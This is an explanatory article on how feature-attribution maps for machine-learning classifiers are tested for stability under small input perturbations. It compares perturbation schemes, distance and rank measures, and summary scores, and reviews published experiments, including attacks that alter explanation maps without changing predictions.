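# Stability of feature-attribution maps under small input perturbations, and what the model's own robustness lets it show

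## Attribution maps and what it means for one to be stable

A feature-attribution map gives each part of an input a score for how much that part mattered to a machine-learning model's prediction. The parts are pixels in an image, words in a sentence, or columns of the applicant's record in a loan application. For an image, software usually displays the map as a heatmap over the picture. People use the maps to check what a prediction depends on. One of the most common ways to check the maps themselves is to change the input slightly, compute the map again and see whether it has stayed the same. A large change sometimes reflects a flaw in the method that produced the map, but it may also occur because the model itself behaves differently at the two inputs.

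Most of the models in this literature are classifiers. A classifier takes an input $x=(x_1,\dots,x_d)$ with $d$ features and computes a raw score, the logit, for each class. The softmax then converts the logits into probabilities, and the model predicts the class with the highest logit. Here $f(x)$ denotes the logit of the predicted class. The input gradient $\nabla f(x)$ is the list of partial derivatives $\partial f/\partial x_i$, each of which is the rate at which the logit changes as feature $i$ increases with the others held fixed. The gradient describes the model only very close to $x$.

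### The attribution methods

Attribution methods, which produce the maps, fall into two broad groups. Some use gradients or a similar backward pass through the network. Others remove or alter features and record how the output changes. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, describe both groups in one notation.

The simplest map is the gradient itself, usually as an absolute value $|\partial f/\partial x_i|$ for each pixel. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman applied it to deep image networks in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013), and the name "saliency map" has stuck. Its known weakness is saturation: where the logit has levelled off, a feature can have a gradient near zero even though removing it would change the prediction. Gradient times input multiplies each derivative by the value of the feature, $x_i\,\partial f/\partial x_i$. Integrated Gradients,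 which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), adds up the gradients along the straight line from a baseline input $x'$, such as a black image, to $x$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha .$$

The scores then sum to exactly $f(x)-f(x')$, a property known as completeness.

SmoothGrad averages the gradient map over many copies of the input, with a little random noise added to each. Grad-CAM is for convolutional image networks and works at a coarser scale. It takes the grids of activations $A^k$ in the last convolutional layer, weights each by the average gradient $\alpha_k$ of the logit with respect to that grid, adds them up and sets negative values to zero, giving $\max(0,\sum_k \alpha_k A^k)$. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the output score and divides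 it backwards layer by layer, in proportion to what each unit contributed to the next layer, so that the total stays the same. LRP does not take derivatives, but it belongs with the gradient methods because a common variant reduces to gradient times input in a network of rectified linear units (units that output zero for any negative input) with no bias terms.

The second group needs no access to the inside of the model. Occlusion covers one patch of the input with a neutral value and takes the drop in the output as the score of that patch, $f(x)-f(x_{\text{patch covered}})$. Zeiler and Fergus used it on image networks in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013). LIME makes many altered copies of the input, runs the model on each, and fits a simple linear model to the results, with more weight on the copies closest to the original; the coefficients are the scores. Shapley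 values come from the theory of cooperative games. The score of feature $i$ is its average contribution over all the orders in which one could add the features one at a time:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big].$$

Here $N$ is the set of all features, and $v(S)$ is the model's output when only the features in $S$ have their real values and the rest take values from reference data. Computing the sum exactly takes $2^d$ evaluations, so the SHAP family of tools mostly estimates it from samples.

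These definitions can give very different scores even for a toy model with two features. Sarpong and Commey take $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1x_2$ at the input $(1,1)$. With a baseline of $(0,0)$, Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value both give each feature a score of ½. With a baseline of $(1,0)$, Integrated Gradients gives $(0,1)$, because only the second feature differs from the baseline. Gradient times input gives $(1,1)$, and so does occlusion with zeros, since setting either feature to zero makes the product zero. Each map is a correct measurement of a different thing, whereas stability concerns one method compared with itself.

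### Why people ask for stable maps

The usual motivating example is medical. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) imagine a clinician with a pathology image that a model has classified as malignant. She examines the section of tissue that the heatmap marks, and perhaps takes the biopsy there. She then sees a second image that she cannot tell apart from the first. The model again predicts malignancy, but the heatmap marks a quite different section, and she has no obvious way to choose between the two sites. This is also a security concern, because someone who can alter the image slightly could draw her attention away from the tumour, and she could not detect this from the diagnosis, which would stay the same.

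*What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022), a survey of how researchers define the properties of explanations mathematically, gives a more general reason to want stability. People tend to assume that an explanation for one input also holds for inputs that look similar to them. If it doesn't, they will apply the explanation where it is wrong. The survey also reports that users trust stable explanations more. That is a good reason to want stability, but a slightly awkward one, because users may also trust a stable map that is wrong about the model.

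### Prediction robustness, map stability and faithfulness

Predictions are fragile too, and researchers knew this before they tested maps. In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues showed that a network would misclassify images after changes too small for a person to see. These altered images are called adversarial examples. A year later Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy published the fast gradient sign method, which makes them in one step by shifting every pixel by the same small amount $\epsilon$ in whichever direction increases the model's error. The altered image is $x+\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L)$, where $L$ is the training loss. Like many attribution maps, it is computed mainly from an input gradient.

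A small change to the input is not always a small change for the model, and random noise is sometimes enough to change the predicted class. In *Rethinking Robustness*, Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) added uniform noise of at most 0.05 to each pixel of an image, and the network misclassified about half of the noisy copies. At 0.06, it misclassified 85%. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.04, it classified only about 25 copies in 1,000 correctly. They chose this single example to motivate a new metric, so the figures should not be taken as typical of networks in general.

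Three properties are easy to confuse. Prediction robustness is how little the model's output or predicted class changes when the input changes slightly, even if the change was chosen to cause an error. Map stability is how little the attribution map changes under the same input changes. Faithfulness is how accurately the map reflects what the model computes from the input. Prediction robustness depends only on the model, while the other two also depend on the attribution method. Faithfulness is the hardest to measure because nobody has a correct map to compare against. Researchers estimate it indirectly, for instance by checking whether the output changes most when they remove the features with the highest scores.

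Any one of map stability, prediction robustness and faithfulness can fail while another holds. A linear model with score $w^\top x$ has the gradient $w$ at every input, so its gradient map is perfectly stable, yet a small perturbation can change the predicted class of an input close to the decision boundary. A method that returned the same map for every input would also be perfectly stable, but it would have no faithfulness.

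The opposite case, a faithful map that is unstable, is the important one, and it occurs even in the product model $x_1x_2$. At the inputs $(0.9,\,1.1)$ and $(1.1,\,0.9)$, the output is 0.99. The gradient map, which is the model's exact derivative at each point, changes from $(1.1,\,0.9)$ at the first input to $(0.9,\,1.1)$ at the second, so the two features swap places in the ranking.

Evidence from language models suggests that map stability is more than a by-product of stable predictions. *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems* (2026) compares explanations before and after changes to the text in 64,800 cases, measuring instability by a flip rate (lower is more stable). It then repeats the analysis on only the cases where the predicted label stayed the same. For BERT, an older text-encoding model, the flip rate barely moved, from 0.475 to 0.471. For the 7-billion-parameter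 version of Qwen, a text-generating model, it fell from 0.147 to 0.125. Label changes therefore account for almost none of the instability in BERT and about a seventh of it in Qwen. But the logits may have shifted a good deal even where the label stayed the same, so these results don't establish where the remaining instability comes from.

### Three senses of "stable"

Subhash and colleagues found that the same property is called robustness in one paper, stability in another, and fidelity in a third. The word "stable" alone covers at least three different comparisons, and a result about one is easily mistaken for a result about another.

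The kind of stability that matters most here is stability under small changes to the input, with the model held fixed. Nauta and colleagues call this property continuity in their review *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022). By their definition, small variations in the input should not cause large changes in the explanation when the model's response is nearly identical. That last condition is important, but many stability tests leave it out.

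Stability can also mean that a method gives the same map when it is run again on the same model and input. The gradient of a fixed model is the same every time. LIME and sampled SHAP may give different results because they draw random samples. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a refused loan where the top three factors in one run shared no feature with the top three in the next. A review of AI for lung cancer, *Applications of artificial intelligence in non–small cell lung cancer*, defines stability as "repeatability across runs". A plain gradient map always meets that definition, even if changing one pixel of the input alters the map greatly.

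The remaining sense of stability is that the map for an input changes little when the model is retrained on the same data from different random starting weights. Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues (2026), in *Signal or noise?*, tested this on electrocardiograms. For each of nine diagnoses, they trained ten networks that differed only in the random seed and compared the maps that 12 attribution methods gave for the same heartbeat. The average area under the ROC curve (where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance) was above 0.95 for every diagnosis, but the maps varied considerably between seeds. For most methods, the average correlation between seeds was between 0.41 and 0.65. SmoothGrad had the highest, at 0.82, and Guided Grad-CAM, a hybrid of Grad-CAM and a modified backward pass, had the lowest, at 0.29.

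Arends and colleagues hold that a reliable method should give similar maps across such models. This is open to doubt, because two networks can reach the same accuracy by relying on different parts of the signal, and a faithful method should then give different maps. Correlated features make this especially likely, because training can settle on either of two features that carry nearly the same information. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), which calls feature rankings stable when they agree across separately trained models, simulates the effect with 30 models and two groups of five correlated features. The order was unstable for 7 of the 20 within-group pairs when the two classes were equally common, and for all 20 when one class was five times rarer than the other. According to the paper's subtitle, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when features are collinear, but this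 claim does not concern stability under small input changes.

*Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) separates some of these comparisons by giving input noise and model changes their own scores. Users can also merge the scores into a single number, but doing so loses the distinction.

### Method or model

Ghorbani and colleagues, whose example of a clinician is the standard argument for stable maps, locate the fragility in the network rather than in the attribution methods. A gradient map measures the network's sensitivity at one particular input. After a perturbation it measures the sensitivity at another input, and on their account it is correct both times. Kiourti and colleagues also start from this link between the map and the model, but they criticize the tests. They argue that a score for an attribution method should not depend on how sensitive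 the model is to small perturbations, and that existing scores do. The network does not account for all of the instability, however, because an explanation can also change faster than the function it describes, as Subhash and colleagues point out.

A change in the map can therefore come from the model or from the attribution method. Model-caused instability is change that any faithful method would have to show, because the model's computation is different at the new input. It can be addressed by using a different model, or accepted as a property of the current one. Method-caused instability, such as that from sampling noise, calls for a better attribution method. The clinician cannot tell from her two heatmaps alone which kind of instability she is looking at.

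## How a stability score is computed

A stability score turns the comparison of two heatmaps into a number. To compute one, a tester must choose how to change the input, how to measure the difference between the old and new maps, and how to combine many such differences into one score. Researchers have no standard for any of these choices, and two reasonable procedures can rank the same attribution methods differently. In the formulas below, $\Phi(x)$ is the attribution map for the input $x$, with one score per feature.

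### Changing the input

Random noise takes the least computation. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, drew 50 random inputs around each image, changing each pixel by at most 0.1. *FRInGe* (2026), which proposes a variant of Integrated Gradients, used ten inputs and a limit of 0.02. Sengupta and colleagues used Gaussian noise and 500 samples to measure behaviour under ordinary variation rather than under attack.

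A perturbation radius means little unless the tester states the norm used to measure it. The images in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, have 784 pixels. Uniform noise of up to 0.1 per pixel typically moves such an image a Euclidean distance of about 1.6, and changing every pixel by the full 0.1 moves it 2.8. A radius of 0.1 therefore allows much larger changes when it limits each pixel than when it limits Euclidean distance.

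Scores computed with random noise also tend to overstate stability. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, a random step has only a small component along any one direction. The same uniform noise moves an MNIST image by about 0.06 along a given direction, while a perturbation aimed along that direction can move it by up to 2.8 within the same limit. If the map is sensitive in only a few directions, random samples will probably miss them.

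The alternative is to search for the worst case. In *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) searched within a radius of 0.1 of each input for the point where the map changed most relative to the distance moved. Because most attribution methods offer no convenient gradient to follow, they used Bayesian optimization, which fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to pick the next point to try. They allowed 200 evaluations per input, or 40 for LIME and SHAP, which are slower to run. The result is a lower bound on the worst case, and it is usually lower when the search uses fewer evaluations.

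Small artificial changes make no sense for some data. COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants that researchers use to study predictions of reoffending, consists of categorical variables, which have no small increments. For this dataset, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola compared each record in a test set of about 600 with the others within the radius, so every input was real. The result therefore depends on how close together the records are, and a record with no close neighbours gets no score. Two real people who are close in the data may also differ in a way that ought to change the explanation.

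Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), in *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?*, make artificial inputs that stay close to the data. Adding independent noise to each column of a table can produce combinations of values that never occur, and a network's behaviour on these may have little to do with how it treats real records. They group the validation records into clusters of about ten and find each cluster's medoid, its most central record. To perturb a record, they randomly choose one of the five medoids nearest to its own cluster's medoid and move the numerical features about 5% of the way towards it. Each categorical feature has a 5% chance of taking the chosen medoid's value. They make 100 such neighbours and discard any that change the predicted class. They tune the settings beforehand so that on average at least 95% are kept.

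Maps were more stable under the medoid-based changes than under random noise. This is not evidence that the medoid-based changes are the right choice, because Vascotto and colleagues had required in advance that a good estimator give higher scores for perturbations that follow the data. In a more informative test, they trained three networks on each dataset and checked whether the stability score could separate records on which the networks agreed from those on which they disagreed. With maps that combined three attribution methods, the medoid-based changes did better on five of the seven datasets that allowed the comparison, but random noise did clearly better on the Adult dataset, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.83 against 0.70.

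Perturbations of tabular data must also account for units, since a change of 1 in age is not comparable to a change of 1 in income. *Beyond Detection Accuracy* (2026), a study of intrusion detection in networks of connected devices, scales the noise for each feature to 1% of its interquartile range, the spread of the middle half of its values. It perturbs only nine continuous traffic statistics and accepts a perturbation only if the predicted class stays the same and the confidence stays similar. Kiourti and colleagues go further and include the model's outputs in the definition of "similar" inputs.

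### Comparing two maps

The simplest comparison is the Euclidean distance $\|\Phi(x)-\Phi(x')\|_2$, the square root of the summed squared differences between the scores. This distance depends on the map's scale, so multiplying a method's scores by ten also multiplies its distances by ten. Yeh et al. and *FRInGe* therefore scale each map to unit length first. The distance then ranges from 0 for identical maps to 2 for exact opposites, and two maps of positive scores with no feature in common are about 1.41 apart.

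Even with this step, figures can be hard to compare. For MNIST gradient maps multiplied by the image, Yeh and colleagues report an average largest change of 0.56 in one table and 2.32 in another. Two maps of unit length can be at most 2 apart, so the two figures cannot be on the same scale.

Rank correlation avoids the problem of scale by keeping only the order of the features. *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) ranks the features by the absolute value of their scores, before and after the change to the input. If $D_i$ is the number of places by which feature $i$ has moved in the ranking, Spearman's correlation is

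$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\,(D_1^2+D_2^2+\dots+D_d^2)}{d^3-d}.$$

Spearman's correlation is 1 when two maps rank the features in the same order and −1 when the order is reversed. Kendall's correlation is the number of feature pairs that keep their order minus the number that swap, divided by the total number of pairs. Because the features are ranked by absolute value, neither correlation detects a feature that goes from strongly supporting the prediction to strongly opposing it. Cosine similarity, which *Beyond Detection Accuracy* computes alongside Spearman's, takes the sign into account.

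Both correlations give the unimportant features as much weight as the important ones, and in an image most pixels are unimportant. Top-k overlap counts only the features that a user would notice. If $S$ is the set of the $k$ highest-scored features before the change and $T$ is the set after it, the overlap is $|S\cap T|/k$. Some studies report the Jaccard index, $|S\cap T|/|S\cup T|$, which is lower for the same pair of maps. If two of the top four features stay in the top four, the overlap is 0.5 and the Jaccard index is 0.33.

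None of these measures uses the position of a pixel, so *Uncertainty Gating* switches to structural similarity for images. This measure compares two maps $a$ and $b$ window by window through their means $\mu$, variances $\sigma^2$ and covariance $\sigma_{ab}$:

$$\mathrm{SSIM}(a,b)=\frac{(2\mu_a\mu_b+c_1)(2\sigma_{ab}+c_2)}{(\mu_a^2+\mu_b^2+c_1)(\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2+c_2)},$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are small constants that prevent division by zero. The shift of the centre of mass uses position most directly. The centre is the average position of the pixels, weighted by their scores, and the measure is how far it moves.

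A strip of eight pixels is enough to show how much these measures can differ. Suppose the map is

$$(0,\,2,\,5,\,4,\,1,\,0,\,0,\,0),$$

and that after a small change to the input the same pattern appears one pixel further right, as $(0,0,2,5,4,1,0,0)$, or two pixels further right, as $(0,0,0,2,5,4,1,0)$.

The two highest scores are at pixels 3 and 4. After a shift of one pixel they are at 4 and 5, so one of the original two pixels is still in the top two and the overlap is 0.5. After a shift of two pixels they are at 5 and 6, and the overlap is 0. The centre of mass starts at $(2\cdot2+3\cdot5+4\cdot4+5\cdot1)/12=3.33$ and moves one pixel in the first case and two in the second.

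For the rank correlation, the four zeros share the average of the four lowest ranks, so the ranks of the original map from left to right are 2.5, 6, 8, 7, 5, 2.5, 2.5 and 2.5. The short formula is not exact when there are ties, so we use the ordinary correlation between the two lists of ranks. This is $23.25/37=0.63$ for the shift of one and $-2.5/37=-0.07$ for the shift of two.

| Measure | Shift of one pixel | Shift of two pixels | Value for identical maps |
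|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance, unit-length maps | 0.72 | 1.20 | 0 |
| Spearman rank correlation | 0.63 | −0.07 | 1 |
| Top-2 overlap | 0.50 | 0 | 1 |
| Structural similarity (whole strip as one window, constants set to zero) | 0.57 | −0.18 | 1 |
| Shift of the centre of mass | 1 pixel | 2 pixels | 0 |

The map that has moved two pixels is almost unrelated to the original by every measure except the last. Top-2 overlap is 0, as it would be if the two pixels had jumped to the far end of the strip. Structural similarity does no better here, because with a single window it reduces to the ordinary correlation of the scores. The centre of mass gives a more sensible answer here but fails in other cases. For example, a map with all its weight on pixels 4 and 5 has the same centre as one with all its weight on pixels 1 and 8.

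Whether a small shift in the attribution map should count as a large change depends on the data. A shift of two pixels is barely noticeable in a photograph 224 pixels wide. In a loan application, neighbouring columns may hold unrelated variables, so a shift of one column could move the attribution from income to age and completely change the explanation.

### Why random noise can look like an attack

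Kamath, Mittal and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions* (2024) that top-k overlap makes attribution methods for images seem more fragile than they are, because it drops sharply when important pixels move by only one or two positions. By such measures, a random perturbation can look as strong as an attack designed to change the map.

Their alternative counts near misses. Let $N_w(S)$ be the set of all pixels within $w$ rows and $w$ columns of some pixel in $S$. They replace the overlap $|S\cap T|/k$ with two quantities,

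$$\frac{|S\cap N_w(T)|}{k}\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{|T\cap N_w(S)|}{k},$$

which they call precision and recall. They name the family of measures LENS, for "locality-sensitive". With $w=0$, both are ordinary top-k overlap. On the eight-pixel strip, a tolerance of one pixel raises the score for the shift of one from 0.5 to 1, and for the shift of two from 0 to 0.5. With a tolerance of two pixels, both shifts score 1. There is also a version for rank correlation, which averages each score with its neighbours before ranking. On the strip it makes little difference: the correlation rises from 0.63 to 0.69 for the shift of one and from −0.07 to 0 for the shift of two.

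The measures were tested on ResNet50, a standard image network, with photographs from ImageNet. The perturbation raised or lowered each pixel's value at random and was not designed to change the attribution map.

| Attribution method | Top-k overlap | With a tolerance of three pixels | With tolerance and spread-out pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.38 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.29 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
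| Integrated Gradients | 0.26 | 0.71 | 0.84 |

Random noise replaced about three-quarters of the top pixels in the Integrated Gradients map, as measured by ordinary overlap. Most of that loss disappears if a top pixel can shift by up to three pixels and still count as a match. The gap between the strict and tolerant scores is just as large for deliberate attacks on smaller images. Kamath and colleagues applied an attack that Ghorbani and colleagues had designed to lower top-k overlap. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing images, the average overlap for Integrated Gradients fell to around 40%. With a tolerance of one pixel, precision was above 90%, because most of the important pixels had moved only to neighboring positions.

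The last column of the table also reflects a change in how the top pixels are chosen. Top pixels often cluster in one part of an image, so Kamath and colleagues pick them one at a time and exclude the area around each before picking the next. For one picture of a flower under attack, ordinary overlap was 0.14, and a tolerance of two pixels raised recall only to 0.40. With the pixels also spread out, recall was 0.95. Spreading them out changes the map a user would see as well as the comparison, so the 0.95 does not show that the original map was stable.

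A tolerance also raises the score that two unrelated maps would get by chance. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels and $k=1000$, two random sets of top pixels overlap by about 2%. A tolerance of three pixels puts a 7-by-7 window of 49 pixels around each top pixel. If no two top pixels lie within three positions of each other, the 1,000 windows cover at least a third of the image and could cover nearly all of it, so two unrelated maps could score anywhere from about 0.3 to almost 1. The values of 0.83 to 0.85 in the last column are hard to interpret without knowing the chance score. The middle column has the same problem to a lesser degree, depending on how scattered the top pixels are.

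Kamath and colleagues also showed people pairs of maps, one from before a perturbation and one from after it, and counted 70% of the answers as agreeing with their measure and 30% with top-k overlap. This way of counting favours their measure, because they credited it when people found the maps the same, found them different but both relevant to the image, or preferred the perturbed map, and credited top-k overlap only when people preferred the original map. The survey suggests that many of the changed maps still looked reasonable to people, which is a weaker claim than saying the maps stayed the same.

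### From many comparisons to one number

With a set of perturbed inputs and a way to compare maps, a tester still has to summarize the results. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola divide each change in the map by the change in the input that caused it and take the largest value. This is the local Lipschitz ratio:

$$L(x,r)=\max_{0<\|x'-x\|\le r}\frac{\|\Phi(x)-\Phi(x')\|}{\|x-x'\|}.$$

A ratio of 5 means that somewhere within the radius, the map changed five times as much as the input. They describe the ratio as unitless and say no single value is ideal, so they use it only to compare methods. But multiplying a map by ten multiplies its ratio by ten, so comparing methods is fair only if their maps are on the same scale.

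Yeh and colleagues drop the division. Their max-sensitivity is the largest change in the map anywhere within the radius:

$$\mathrm{SENS}_{\max}(x,r)=\max_{\|x'-x\|\le r}\|\Phi(x')-\Phi(x)\|.$$

The two are linked. For any $x'$ within the radius, the change in the map is at most $L(x,r)$ times the distance $\|x'-x\|$, which is at most $r$. Hence

$$\mathrm{SENS}_{\max}(x,r)\le r\,L(x,r).$$

A small ratio therefore guarantees a small max-sensitivity, but the reverse does not hold. A network of rectified linear units is piecewise linear, so its gradient is constant within each piece and jumps at the borders. Suppose the gradient map changes by 0.5 across a border. Two inputs on opposite sides that are 0.01 apart give a ratio of 50, and two that are 0.001 apart give 500. The ratio has no upper limit, so the result of a search depends on the closest pair it tries. Max-sensitivity is 0.5 for both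 pairs. Yeh and colleagues prefer max-sensitivity for this reason, and because random sampling is enough to estimate it.

Sarpong and Commey describe max-sensitivity as one of two measures from Yeh and colleagues that have become standard, but the name does not always refer to the same quantity. *FRInGe* reports a "max sensitivity" that divides by the size of the perturbation, which makes it a sampled Lipschitz ratio. It notes that a maximum over ten random samples only approximates the worst case. Adding samples can only raise the maximum or leave it unchanged, so scores from ten and 50 samples are not directly comparable.

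An average describes the typical change instead of the largest one, so for perturbations within the radius it cannot exceed max-sensitivity. Methods often rank in the same order on both measures, at least when both come from random samples. *Playing the network backward* (2026) reports a maximum of 1.45 and an average of 1.07 for the plain gradient, 1.20 and 0.95 for Integrated Gradients, and 0.74 and 0.60 for SmoothGrad.

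Sengupta and colleagues base their reliability score on the average. The part of it that covers input noise, ERI-S, starts from the expected drift of the map under Gaussian noise $\delta$ and converts it to a number between 0 and 1, where 1 is perfectly stable:

$$\Delta_S(x)=\mathbb{E}_{\delta}\big[d\big(\Phi(x),\Phi(x+\delta)\big)\big],\qquad \text{ERI-S}(x)=\frac{1}{1+\Delta_S(x)}.$$

Here $d$ is any measure of the difference between two maps. If $d$ is the Euclidean distance and the noise stays within the radius $r$, the inequality above gives $\text{ERI-S}(x)\ge 1/(1+r\,L(x,r))$.

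Scores from different datasets are not comparable, even though they share a fixed range. Sengupta and colleagues found that Integrated Gradients had an average drift of 0.997 on recordings of brain activity, which corresponds to a score of 0.50. The same method scored 0.99 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. They leave CIFAR-10 out of their main table because drift in high-dimensional images is not directly comparable to drift in other kinds of data.

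The score also depends on whether distances are averaged before or after conversion. *MESD* (2026) uses the same conversion as ERI-S, $1/(1+\text{distance})$, but applies it to each perturbation's distance before averaging. Suppose nine perturbations leave the map unchanged and the tenth changes it by 9. The average drift is 0.9, so the ERI-S formula gives $1/1.9=0.53$. The *MESD* formula gives $(9\cdot1+0.1)/10=0.91$. The maximum drift, which a worst-case tester would report, is 9. A rare but large change has little effect on the *MESD* score because one perturbation out of ten can lower it by at most 0.1.

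A tester also needs a threshold to decide whether a score is high enough. Vascotto and colleagues average the Spearman correlation over each record's neighbours and suggest 0.80 as a default threshold. On a mushroom dataset that their networks classified without error, 98.8% of the records failed. The researchers attribute this to using the same threshold for every dataset.

### The 2018 experiments

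Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola were among the first to measure stability across many attribution methods. They began with synthetic data with only two features. LIME and SHAP gave stable maps for a linear classifier, but their maps for a small neural network varied considerably between some neighbouring inputs. Since the methods were the same, the type of model affected the result.

Their main comparison used a convolutional network trained on MNIST and seven attribution methods: the gradient, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, LRP, occlusion, LIME and SHAP. They first added Gaussian noise to a digit without searching for the worst case. The probability of the predicted class barely changed, but the maps changed considerably, and those of LIME and occlusion sometimes changed dramatically. They then ran the worst-case search on 100 test digits and found that small perturbations affected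 every method significantly, LIME most of all. They attribute this to LIME scoring whole patches of adjacent pixels (superpixels) and leaving most of them at zero, so that a small change to the input can switch an entire patch on or off in the map. Across all their experiments, the methods that query the model on altered inputs were less stable than those that use gradients.

The search covered only a few larger photographs because full statistics would have taken too long to compute. In one, a ResNet, a much deeper image network, classified a dog as a bull mastiff with a probability of 0.7308. The search found a version of the photograph that a person would see as almost identical, and the network gave it the same class with a probability of 0.7307, but the gradient map was very different. This clearly shows that a map can change while the prediction does not, but it is a worst case for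 a single image and doesn't show how often such changes occur.

LIME's result is harder to interpret because LIME samples randomly. *SAM* (2020) found that LIME maps for the same image differed considerably when only the random seed changed. This noise does not shrink as two inputs get closer together, but the denominator of the Lipschitz ratio does. Unless the tester fixes the seed, the ratio can therefore become very large even if the model is perfectly smooth. The smaller search budget tends to lower the ratio, since 40 evaluations are less likely than 200 to find the worst case. Vascotto and colleagues left LIME and SHAP out of their own tests because both are known to be unstable.

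The next study ranked the methods differently. Yeh and colleagues measured max-sensitivity using random samples and maps scaled to unit length. On MNIST, SHAP scored 0.35, making it more stable than Integrated Gradients at 0.47 and the gradient at 0.56, both multiplied by the image. The order was the same on CIFAR-10, at 0.93, 1.08 and 1.15. The two studies used different networks, scores and versions of the methods, so it's unclear which difference caused the reversal. The claim that gradient methods are more stable than methods based on altered inputs does not hold in general.

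### The perfect score of a map that ignores the input

Yeh and colleagues point out that a useless method can achieve the best possible max-sensitivity. Let $\Phi(x)=c$ for every input, where $c$ is some fixed map. Then $\|\Phi(x')-\Phi(x)\|=\|c-c\|=0$ for every $x'$, so max-sensitivity is 0, the lowest possible value. The other scores are perfect too. The local Lipschitz ratio is 0, the centre of mass never moves, and ERI-S and top-k overlap are both 1. For example, a heatmap with a bright spot in the middle, shown unchanged for every photograph, would get a perfect score and might even look plausible, since photographers tend to put their subject in the centre.

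Sengupta and colleagues tested such a method, a constant map. Its drift was 0, compared with 0.136 for gradient times input. They also measured each method's usefulness by the $R^2$ its top-ranked features achieved, where 1 is a perfect fit and 0 is no better than predicting the average. Gradient times input scored 0.87 and the constant map scored −0.0002. A method that always returned the average map also had no measurable drift, and it scored 0.23.

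No stability score can stand alone for this reason, and Yeh and colleagues pair theirs with a measure of faithfulness that they call infidelity. It takes a large random change $I$ to the input, uses the map to predict how much the output will change, and averages the squared error of the prediction:

$$\mathrm{INFD}(\Phi,f,x)=\mathbb{E}_{I}\Big[\big(I^{\top}\Phi(x)-(f(x)-f(x-I))\big)^2\Big].$$

A map of zeros predicts that the output will never change, so its infidelity is the average squared change in the output, which is large whenever the model responds to the input. Infidelity also depends on which input changes $I$ the tester chooses.

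A method can also move partway towards a constant map, which is harder to detect. Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, follow the same path from baseline to input as Integrated Gradients. At each step they divide the change in the model's output among the features, using weights that depend on the squared gradients and a setting $\tau$. As $\tau$ grows, the weights become more equal, and in the limit every feature gets the same score. Myana, Jha and Wu acknowledge that large values of $\tau$ make it harder to tell features apart. At the settings they tested, stability was on average about 47 times better than the next-best method's.

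In tests of faithfulness, the method led the strongest alternatives by only 0.44% on average. But those tests use only the ranking of the features, which can stay the same even when a map becomes much flatter. Scaling the maps to unit length would not remove flatter maps' advantage in stability, because two nearly flat maps are still close together after scaling. The method also located objects about 24% better than the next-best one, so its maps are far from blank. It is hard to tell from these figures how much of the gain in stability comes from flatter maps.

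## Experiments in which tiny perturbations change the map

In the 2018 experiments, the map for the bull mastiff photograph changed greatly while the prediction stayed the same, but this was only one image. Ghorbani and colleagues had published the first systematic test of the effect a year earlier, using 512 photographs. They also searched for damaging perturbations much more efficiently by following gradients.

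### Changing the map as much as possible

Ghorbani and colleagues set up the attack as an optimization problem. Given an image $x$, they look for the perturbation $\delta$ that solves

$$\max_{\delta}\; D\big(\Phi(x),\,\Phi(x+\delta)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon \;\text{ and the same predicted class.}$$

Here $D$ measures the difference between two maps, and $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any pixel. Each map is first divided by its total score, so that an attack cannot succeed merely by scaling all the scores.

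The attacks use different versions of $D$. The top-k attack lowers the combined score of the $k$ pixels that were originally most important. The centre attack moves the map's centre of mass as far as possible, and the targeted attack raises the scores within a region the attacker picks. Each attack takes 300 steps. At every step it shifts each pixel by 0.5 in whichever direction increases $D$ and pulls back any pixel that has moved by more than $\epsilon$ in total. It returns the image from the step with the largest $D$ at which the network still predicts the original class.

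The map already consists of first derivatives, so a gradient-based search for perturbations that change it requires second derivatives. In a network of rectified linear units, these are zero almost everywhere. Ghorbani and colleagues therefore replaced the units with a smooth approximation, the softplus, during the search. The resulting images also changed the original network's maps.

The main test used SqueezeNet, a compact convolutional network, and 512 ImageNet photographs that the network classified correctly. The attribution methods were the gradient, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT. DeepLIFT compares each unit's activation with its activation on a reference input and passes the differences back to the pixels. As a baseline, Ghorbani and colleagues randomly raised or lowered every pixel by $\epsilon$.

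Even with this random noise, at $\epsilon=8$ (about 3% of the range if pixel values run from 0 to 255), the original and perturbed maps shared on average less than 30% of their top 1,000 pixels for all three methods. The deliberate attacks lowered the overlap much further without changing the predicted class or having much effect on the network's confidence. Integrated Gradients was the hardest method to attack.

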